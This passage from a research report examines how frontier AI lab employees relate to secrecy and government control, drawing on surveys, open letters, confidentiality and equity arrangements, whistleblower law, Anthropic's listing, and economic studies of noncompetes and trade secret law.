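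Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a group closer to frontier research: people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers in many countries, and 524 (17 percent) replied. Those who replied were more likely than the rest to work in universities.

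Participants rated how much they trusted organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 it received from the American public in a 2018 survey. Researchers rated Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind higher than the military, at roughly 1.4 by Aiken and colleagues' comparison. The European Union scored 1.98, and non-governmental scientific associations scored above 2.

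The surveyed researchers' opposition to military work depended heavily on its purpose. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The share was 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers ought to publish. Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent said this of the trained model. Most agreed that institutions should discuss a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. In 2019, then, researchers widely accepted that model weights could stay private but thought that ideas should be public. Those in industry did not differ significantly from those in universities.

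Frontier labs now commonly withhold both. If their staff still hold the 2019 view, many of them are complying with secrecy about algorithmic insights even though it conflicts with how they think science should work. But they may have changed their minds, or the people who cared most about openness may now work elsewhere.

### Surveys since then

RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers from Silicon Valley companies, defense contractors and leading computer science departments between December 2020 and April 2021. CSET puts the response rate at 1.1 percent and notes that RAND asked how comfortable people were with military uses of AI, not whether they would work on them. Most were comfortable with a wide range of uses, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI applying lethal force unsupervised. ExecutiveGov reported that nearly 90 percent thought military force would be justified to defend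 the United States and its NATO allies.

The 2026 surveys covered groups other than AI researchers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries and finds the public willing to accept military AI under some conditions. IST, a security think tank, polled national security professionals between April and July. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* reports that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. None of these polls can substitute for a poll of lab staff, because researchers and the public differed so much in their views on the military in 2019. The main evidence of lab staff's opinions in 2026 is the documents they have signed.

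### Project Maven and the staff letters of 2026

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, a program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google "should not be in the business of war". The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that roughly 4,000 people signed and at least 12 resigned.

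Google let the contract expire and pledged not to work on weapons, and Palantir took over the project. Microsoft staff also protested that year against their company's bid for a Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft went ahead with the bid and won. In February 2025 Google dropped its weapons pledge.

A year later, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gave an early count of more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI. The Next Web later put the totals at about 800 and 100. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that in March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and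 Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic had already put its model on classified systems, so people could support the company without opposing classified work.

A third group did oppose classified work. On April 27 more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive not to let the Pentagon use the company's AI in classified operations, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Other outlets soon reported more than 600 signers. Two fifths of the signers worked in Google's AI division, and a similar share in its cloud business.

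They argued that Google could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting any limits in the contract, because Google cannot see what happens on a classified network that has no connection to its own systems. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organizer said in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Another asked Google to reject them "for now", which leaves open accepting such work later under better safeguards. Google signed the deal on the day the letter went out, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

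This letter comes closest to a protest against classification, but it concerns secrecy about how a customer uses a finished model. The signers feared that officials would hide those uses from them. If officials instead classified a training method, the researchers who developed it would still know what it did, provided they got clearances. The letter is therefore good evidence that some staff distrust secrecy that prevents them from checking for abuse, but weak evidence that they would refuse to keep a technique secret for the government.

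Some staff have made a similar complaint about companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how, in 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports a similar demand from DeepMind researchers.

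### Staff who want the government to act

"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, suggests that some lab staff want the state's help. Its first signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324 signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their reason was that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

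The signers did not ask for a pause or mention classification, and Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague. But an international agreement on pace would probably require labs to show officials more of their work, so the signers presumably accept some government access to it. Someone could consistently sign both this statement and the Google letter, wanting the state to supervise AI companies while objecting to secret military use of the companies' products.

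Chief executives and chief scientists also signed "Pacing the Frontier", so an employee who added their name took little risk and may even have pleased their employer. About a third of those who signed the Google letter withheld their names, which The Next Web attributed to fear of retaliation. A signature on the Google letter is therefore probably better evidence of strong feeling.

### Four objections

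A researcher who says she would not work for the government may be objecting to military use, the administration in office, losing the right to publish, or vetting. The table lists judgments about how each objection would apply if officials classified a lab's training method without putting it to military use.

| Objection | Would it apply to classifying the method? | Would it apply to a company's secrecy too? |
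|---|---|---|
| Military use | Only indirectly, if staff expect officials to use the method for weapons later | Yes, if the company sells to the military |
| The administration in office | Yes, until a government they trust replaces it | Only where the company cooperates with that administration |
| Loss of publication | Yes | Yes, if the company also withholds the method |
| Vetting | Yes, and it would exclude many foreign staff | Much less, since company checks are usually lighter |

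Surveys and open letters provide far more evidence about military use than about other government work. In the 2020 survey, some respondents explained in their own words why someone might refuse Pentagon work, and 59 percent of them mentioned causing harm. This objection would matter a great deal if a government took over a lab to build weapons, but much less if it only wanted to keep a technique from a foreign rival.

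Researchers also raised the loss of publication in 2020, when research constraints were the second most common reason for refusing. But that concern cannot explain why a researcher would prefer a frontier lab to a classified program if neither would let her publish. At most, she might prefer the lab because its secrets expire sooner or its managers sometimes approve a paper.

If researchers really do prefer corporate to state secrecy, the other two objections are more likely to be the reason, but there is little evidence on either. Only two people in the 2020 survey cited the first Trump administration, which was then in office, though feelings may have hardened since. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes fighting the Pentagon deal from inside the company, and argues that Google could work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand Trump makes. This is one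 person's account, but if many of his colleagues agree, their resistance to the state might ease after an election. The evidence on vetting is little more than the clearance option in CSET's survey, which included too few non-citizens to show whether they felt differently.

### Signatures, intentions and conduct

Signers of open letters are self-selected, so a list of their names does not show what non-signers believe. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees, so 600 signers were about 0.3 percent of its staff. That figure understates support among researchers, because most Alphabet employees do not build AI models and some who agreed may have been afraid to sign.

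Stated intentions may not predict conduct very well. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The resignations over Maven that The Next Web counted equaled about 0.3 percent of the signers. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Maven analyzed video and Google dropped the contract before most people had to decide. But threatening to resign is much less risky than resigning, particularly for someone with a mortgage or a work visa.

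The workforce has also changed since 2020. Anthropic did not yet exist when CSET ran its survey, and Google still had its pledge against weapons work. People who joined Google after February 2025 could have known that the pledge was gone, which may have deterred the strongest opponents of weapons work. But lab staff now know that the military uses their models, and some who were neutral about a hypothetical contract in 2020 may no longer be.

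A better survey could borrow CSET's experimental method. Researchers at several labs would read about the same secrecy rule for the same technique, with the same pay and right to appeal, but some would read that their employer imposed the rule and others that a government agency did. A second version could add a background check, and a third could promise that the military would not use the technique. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a difference of 15 percentage points between two versions would take about 175 people for each, more than CSET's entire sample.

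## Contracts, pay and departures: what ties lab staff to confidentiality

Lab staff have signed confidentiality contracts, whatever they think of secrecy, and most own shares in their employer. These ties weaken as shares vest and people leave.

### What staff sign

A new employee at an American technology company usually signs a confidentiality and invention agreement. She promises not to disclose the company's confidential information, or use it for anyone else, during or after the job. She also gives the company ownership of what she invents at work and agrees to return its files when she leaves. Many agreements add a promise not to bring in a former employer's secrets, which helps the company defend itself if that employer sues.

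A non-disparagement clause forbids a former employee from criticizing the company, even truthfully, whereas a confidentiality agreement still lets her call it reckless as long as she reveals nothing secret. Companies usually put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and pay people extra for signing.

California's ban on noncompetes leaves American labs few ways to delay an employee's move to a rival, but British law is more permissive. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had noncompetes with some of its staff in Britain. They lasted six months for some researchers working on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers, and DeepMind kept paying them while they waited. English courts enforce such terms only if they go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests.

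Paid leave protects algorithmic insights by delaying a researcher's next job until some of what she knows is out of date. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, it doesn't depend on the company detecting a breach. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as the estimate in the RAND study suggests, a year's progress cuts it to about 35 percent of its original level.

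The practice also caused resentment. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research leader who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and noncompetes. Microsoft competes with DeepMind, so he had an interest in saying this. Still, the complaint suggests that researchers put up with corporate secrecy partly because it normally leaves them free to change employers.

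### Vesting and share sales

Shares often make up a large part of a lab researcher's pay, and they usually vest over several years. An employee who leaves halfway through a typical four-year schedule forfeits half the shares. Many companies also set a "cliff", a minimum period before any shares vest. OpenAI scrapped its six-month cliff in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, so new recruits no longer risked leaving without any shares.

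Employees of a private company generally need its permission to sell even the shares they fully own, so they wait for it to arrange a sale. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic completed a larger purchase in April 2026, worth about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share.

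Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list, although the parent companies of Google DeepMind and xAI were already public.

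OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signaled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By November it was reportedly considering a listing in 2027. Until it lists, its staff depend on share sales that the company organizes.

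Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot freely sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, a restriction called a lock-up. The co-founders and largest holders may have to wait up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results.

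Staff had already earned most of this wealth before the listing. On September 30, people with options to buy Anthropic shares had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. In June, the company also had about $23.7 billion of restricted stock units (promises of shares) that it had not yet recorded as an expense, mostly for work that staff had yet to do. Those units come to roughly $4 million per employee, though the filing does not show how unevenly they are spread.

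The financial tie depends more on when someone joined than on which secrets they know. An assistant hired in 2021 may own a fortune outright, while a senior researcher hired in 2026 may know the most valuable new techniques and hold mostly unvested shares. Anthropic therefore has the strongest financial hold over some of the people with the most current knowledge, at least until their shares vest.

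### A worked example

A hypothetical engineer named Joan joins a lab with a grant of 40,000 shares, of which 10,000 vest each year. After two years, a rival offers her a job. The shares are worth $80 each, close to Anthropic's offer price. The example ignores taxes and anything she has to pay for the shares.

| | Private lab that can cancel vested shares | Private lab that cannot | Listed lab, after the lock-up |
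|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares she gives up by leaving | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Vested shares at risk if she refuses to sign a promise not to criticize the company | $1.6 million | None | None |
| Cash she can raise as soon as she leaves | None | None | $1.6 million |

Joan gives up the same unvested shares in all three cases. They give her a reason to stay, but no reason to keep quiet once she has left. A rival that wants her badly enough can also replace them.

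Her vested shares matter more after she leaves. If the lab can cancel them or keep her out of its share sales, $1.6 million of her wealth depends on its goodwill. Once she can sell freely, the lab loses that leverage. Owning the shares is only a weak reason for silence, because a leak that cut the company's value by 1 percent would cost her $16,000.

Being able to sell her shares may nevertheless make Joan more likely to stay the full four years. While the lab was private, she might have valued her unvested shares at only 60 percent of their paper price, or $960,000, because she could not be sure she would ever sell them. After the listing, they are worth the full $1.6 million to her. A listing can therefore give the company more leverage over current staff but less over people who have left.

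A rising share price has a similar effect. Joan's unvested shares would have been worth about $518,000 at Anthropic's April price and $1.94 million at the first day's closing price.

Anthropic's lock-up should end by about the middle of May 2027. If money is the main reason its staff stay quiet, both departures and disclosures should rise over the following months. A rise in departures alone would show only that staff had enough money to leave. The listing also gives staff a new legal reason for caution, because anyone who trades on inside knowledge of an important unreleased model, or tips off a friend who then trades, risks prosecution under securities law.

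### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, after two well-known researchers had left OpenAI, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Piper reported that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which she thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

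OpenAI told departing staff in its termination letter that they had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested shares. The release came with non-disparagement terms that lasted for life, and the company offered nothing in return except the shares, which staff had already earned.

Altman apologized the day after Piper's article appeared. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai" (quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

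Vox then published documents that made it harder for OpenAI's leaders to claim they hadn't known about the terms. Altman had reportedly signed some of the company papers that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, and other executives had signed the termination letter and the agreement itself. Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign, which is about the minimum in California, where employers must allow at least five business days. Vox also found language that let OpenAI block former employees from selling their shares. While a company is private, that could hurt them almost as much as canceling the shares.

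On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested shares and would not do so. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former staff from the ones they had signed. The main exception was agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but staff had to decide whether to sign without knowing whether it would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity, which The New York Times described as the vast majority of his net worth. He kept the equity, but because he had expected to lose it, his refusal is unusually good evidence that he acted on principle.

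Other labs used non-disparagement terms too. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained them, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Before May 2024, outsiders could not tell former employees who had no complaints from those who feared losing their savings. The episode is weaker evidence about technical secrets, because the outcry was over a ban on criticism. OpenAI kept its ordinary confidentiality rules, and they drew no comparable protest.

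### "A Right to Warn" and whistleblower law

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, appeared on June 4, 2024, twelve days after the reversal. Six of its thirteen signers stayed anonymous. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signers involved nothing illegal.

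The signers asked companies to accept four commitments:

- not to ban or punish criticism about risks, including by withholding vested equity;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to allow open discussion of risks, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

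The last two show that the letter's signers mostly accepted commercial secrecy but objected to its scope. They accepted that companies may protect techniques, and asked people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Their demand concerned safety hazards, and they were willing to break confidentiality over those as a last resort.

American law now gives lab staff several partial protections. The table also includes a federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

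| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone who reveals a trade secret on these terms | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with power to act |
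| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud, including fraud on shareholders, and breaches of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or people inside the company |

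The trade secret immunity covers a broad range of people, but it protects them only from liability under trade secret law, not from being fired. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and those that don't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

SB 53 bans retaliation and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. But its special protections cover only staff whose job includes managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

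Anthropic's employees gained protection under Sarbanes-Oxley when the company went public. An employee punished for reporting that managers misled investors about a model's safety might now have a federal retaliation claim. OpenAI's staff would have weaker grounds for such a claim while their company remains private.

None of these laws clearly protects someone who takes a technical secret to a newspaper. In that respect a lab researcher is much like a person with a security clearance, who can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress but not to the press. The federal bill would do most to close the gap the letter identified, because it would cover serious dangers that break no law.

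### Mission and money

Economists have measured how much pay some scientists will give up to publish. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received more than one job offer. He compared the offers each person received, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered roughly a quarter less pay.

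If an AI researcher valued publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, she would accept about $450,000 from a lab that let her publish over $600,000 from a secretive one. Universities usually pay far less than $450,000, so she could dislike secrecy quite strongly and still choose the frontier lab. Stern's sample was small and his biologists were from an earlier generation, so the exact figure may not apply to AI researchers. The finding is still a reason not to treat high pay as proof that researchers don't object to secrecy.

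Staff retention figures can support either explanation. The investment firm SignalFire found in May 2025 that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years after joining. The share was 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

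Even the lab with the best retention had lost a fifth of this group within two years, which means that many people who know a lab's techniques leave it. Some joined their lab's closest competitors. The figures cover people hired before the large rise in AI share prices and do not separate researchers from other staff.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits the company's mission with keeping its staff. When Meta offered some researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, he refused to match them and said that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought". According to Amodei, several employees turned Meta down, and some would not even talk to its chief executive.

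Andrew Benson, who runs the share marketplace Hill, has a more financial explanation. According to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, which draws on CNN, he says few people left Anthropic, because they knew how much money they would lose. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at the listing, counting all promised shares. Many who refused Meta's money probably ended up richer by staying. They could not have been sure of that in 2025, so their refusal is some evidence of commitment, or at least of faith in the company.

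Anthropic seems to worry about the same problem. It asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Candidates can easily guess the answer the company wants, which limits what it can learn by asking.

A resignation is more informative when the person leaving gives something up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He explained his decision in an interview published in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward superintelligence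 and gambling with people's lives, though he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, earlier researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, had typically worked at their companies for years and owned their shares. Coxon, who says he left before his equity vested, gave up more in one sense, but he still holds equity in OpenAI and so has a financial stake in the industry.

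He had spent three years at the two labs working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and presumably knew methods a rival would want. Nothing in Mint's account suggests he revealed any. Fear of a lawsuit or his belief that faster progress is dangerous could explain this.

SB 53 would probably not have helped Coxon. He built models rather than assessing their risks, and he published his warning on social media. He also had no particular violation to report.

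Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, said publicly while still working there that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A company that tolerates such criticism may find it easier to keep its technical secrets, because staff can warn the public without leaking documents.

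### Anthropic's warnings to investors

In the prospectus it filed publicly on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might fail to keep key people and called competition for qualified staff exceptionally intense, according to The Free Press Journal and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A prospectus has to list the main risks to the business, and Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to them.

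Anthropic presented its mission as an advantage in hiring. It also warned that competition, rapid growth or the departure of senior people could pull it away from that mission and damage the culture behind its success, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. A researcher who stays for the mission may leave if she thinks the company has abandoned it, and may then see less reason to protect the company's secrets.

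In its IPO filing, Anthropic named insiders as a threat to its models and other intellectual property. Spies might get jobs under false identities, and outsiders might pressure genuine employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings are poor evidence of how often such things happen, because shareholders can sue over a risk left out of a prospectus, so lawyers include almost every conceivable one.

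According to the filing, staff also have a small formal say in the company's decisions. Anthropic has a special class of employee shares that carry votes on certain matters but have no financial value, and employees get them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The founders still control most decisions. But Elizabeth Anderson thought people who are governed need a say in decisions, among other protections, and few employees of any kind have one.

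### Would the staff of a nationalized lab leave?

Some people doubt that a government could take over a frontier AI lab and keep what makes it valuable. The fullest version of this argument is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, a former engineer at one such lab. jhallard argues that nobody has a reliable recipe for building the best models and that success depends on tacit knowledge, meaning judgment and experience that people cannot fully write down. In jhallard's view, a government can seize documents and computers, but it cannot seize this knowledge or force researchers to stay or do their best work.

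According to jhallard, the damage would start before anyone resigned, as staff worked fewer late nights, communicated more formally and wrote memos to protect themselves. A few senior researchers would then leave, probably beginning with those who study safety, and the remaining teams would lose months reorganizing. Clearance rules would divide the workforce, while investors and customers went elsewhere. The government would then control a company that had fallen behind. By jhallard's estimate, American labs were only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026, so even a short delay could erase their lead.

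The sequence is a thought experiment, as jhallard says, and no government has tried it on a frontier lab. The financial part of the argument has become stronger since it appeared, because it relies on the most important researchers being rich enough to walk away, and Anthropic's listing has made many more of them rich. In a takeover, the government would also have to decide what to do with their unvested shares, and either canceling them or paying them out at once would remove a reason to stay.

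Ordinary federal salaries top out just below $200,000, while Anthropic advertises base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers. The government could get around this by hiring a contractor to run the lab, as it does at Los Alamos, and paying market rates. That would solve the salary problem, but not the problem of researchers who object to working for the administration.

Resigning is also harder than saying one would, as the gap between the 2019 survey and the Maven resignations suggests. Staff would leave only if they wanted something else more than the work itself, which depends on what else is on offer.

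If the government took over one lab, its staff could move to another within days, and their tacit knowledge would stay in the United States. The takeover would mainly strengthen a competitor. If the government took over all the labs, researchers who still wanted to build frontier models would have to go abroad. Others could teach, join a company in another field or retire.

Meta hired leading people from OpenAI and DeepMind at great expense and, in jhallard's view, still did not regain a place among the top labs. jhallard argues from this that talent works only in the right team. The example also suggests that researchers who moved abroad could not easily recreate their lab. They would also need enormous numbers of chips, which the United States can restrict. A mass departure might therefore destroy much of the lab's ability without giving it to anyone else.

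Some researchers have already moved abroad. Shunyu Yao left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent that December. American export rules evidently did not prevent the move, because they control particular technologies and generally do not stop people from taking jobs.

Those rules could still apply to researchers who leave. If the Commerce Department put a training technique on its control list, describing it to a foreign colleague would count as an export even if the conversation took place in Paris. Most unpublished training methods are not on the list now. Such controls would also be very hard to enforce, as trade secret law is, because conversations leave few traces.

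The US government went further with chips in October 2022, when it barred citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips at certain plants in China without a license, wherever they lived and whatever technology they used. American engineers at Chinese chipmakers had to stop work or risk prosecution. A similar rule for AI could restrict the work itself, so nobody would need to establish which technique someone had passed on. But it would not bind a foreign researcher who had gone home, and applying it to jobs in Britain or France would cause a serious quarrel with allies.

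After a takeover, former staff would still have to keep the lab's trade secrets confidential, but anyone who left before signing a government agreement would have made no promise to the state.

An employee on an H-1B work visa who quits has up to 60 days to find another employer or change status, so she may have to stay in a job that a citizen would leave. Officials could exploit this by speeding up visas for cooperative labs, as jhallard suggests, but they could also drive out people a lab needs. Anthropic lists visa decisions affecting its employees among its political risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, so it evidently thinks such decisions could force people to leave.

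The argument that staff would leave is therefore strongest against a hostile takeover of a single lab and weaker against a rule that covers the whole industry. It is weaker still against limited classification, which would leave most researchers with the same employer, pay and colleagues. There, the more plausible danger is that researchers would quietly put in less effort, as jhallard describes, rather than resign en masse, and officials would find that much harder to notice.

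Automation could undermine the argument altogether. jhallard points out that a lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure in ways that one with 15 executives and automated research cannot. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the use of AI to build better AI central to its business plan. If that succeeds, fewer people will have the leverage to resist a government by leaving. Fewer people will also know the lab's techniques, so the company and the state would depend less on researchers' cooperation to keep those techniques secret.

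## Natural experiments: job mobility rules and compulsory secrecy orders

No government has yet taken over a frontier lab or classified its methods, so claims about how the lab's researchers would respond are predictions. But American lawmakers and officials have changed the rules for other inventors on job moves, trade secrets and compulsory secrecy, and economists have measured some of the results.

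A change in the law is useful to economists because it affects some people and leaves similar people alone. Suppose a state starts enforcing noncompetes, and the share of its engineers who change jobs each year falls from 12 to 9 percent. A recession could have caused that drop, so economists would look at similar states that kept their old law. If the share there fell from 12 to 11 percent, they would subtract that one point and attribute the other two to the new law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new law. The assumption is more plausible when lawmakers changed the rule by accident or for unrelated reasons.

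### Free movement between employers

Many people credit California's ban on noncompetes with the rapid job changes in Silicon Valley. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested whether workers there do change jobs more often. It used monthly records from a large government household survey, covering college-educated men in the computer industry in the twenty largest metropolitan areas. Men in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employer in a given month, roughly 40 percent above the sample average.

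Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law plays some part. Californians in other industries moved no more than people in other states, so the ban can't be the whole explanation. No law changed during the study, and Fallick and colleagues warned that they could not rule out other causes such as local culture. According to Virginia Postrel's article *In Silicon Valley Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation*, Rebitzer expects constant movement only in industries where technical uncertainty justifies many experiments, including many that fail. Frontier AI seems to fit that description.

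Michigan provides a better test because its legislature lifted a ban on noncompetes without meaning to. The ban dated from 1905, and an antitrust reform passed in March 1985 repealed the statute that contained it. For *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) interviewed two Michigan labor lawyers who had practiced at the time, one of whom said, "We backed our way into it." They also found no mention of noncompetes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis.

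Marx and colleagues tracked inventors through several decades of patent records, counting a move when someone patented for one company and later for another. They compared Michigan's inventors with those in other states that did not enforce noncompetes, and controlled for changes in the car industry. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to the comparison group. The drop was larger for inventors with company-specific skills and for those who specialized in a narrow technical field. Specialists are affected more because most of the companies that want to hire them compete with their employer, while a general programmer can find work in an unrelated industry.

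*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after the change, and that those who switched earned less. Other research on the change found that noncompetes led inventors to move to states that did not enforce them, especially inventors who collaborated widely and did influential work.

These studies measure the movement of people, not secrets, and a person who changes jobs may keep quiet. Still, economists have long regarded job changes as one of the main ways knowledge spreads between companies, and California law protects the freedom to change jobs. Marx and colleagues also cite a 2003 study of biotechnology by Stuart and Sorenson, which found that after companies went public or were sold, proportionally more new firms appeared in states that did not enforce noncompetes. Anthropic's listing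 could have a similar effect, since many of its researchers work in a state that lets them leave to start a company and now have the money to do so.

### Stronger trade secret law

If free movement makes secrets hard to keep, companies might invest more when the law protects those secrets better. States adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times from 1981 onward, and it strengthened protection more in some states than in others. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) used these differences to study research spending by American businesses between 1979 and 1998. With stronger protection, the average company spent 3.2 percent more on research in pharmaceuticals and 3.1 percent more in computers and office equipment. Spending did not change significantly in industrial machinery or in soaps and cleaners.

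Png's companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, links the same law to 38.6 percent fewer patents. Together, the results suggest that companies did at least as much research but hid more of it. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) found that stronger trade secret law reduced patenting most for processes. Outsiders cannot easily see processes, such as methods for training a model, in the finished product.

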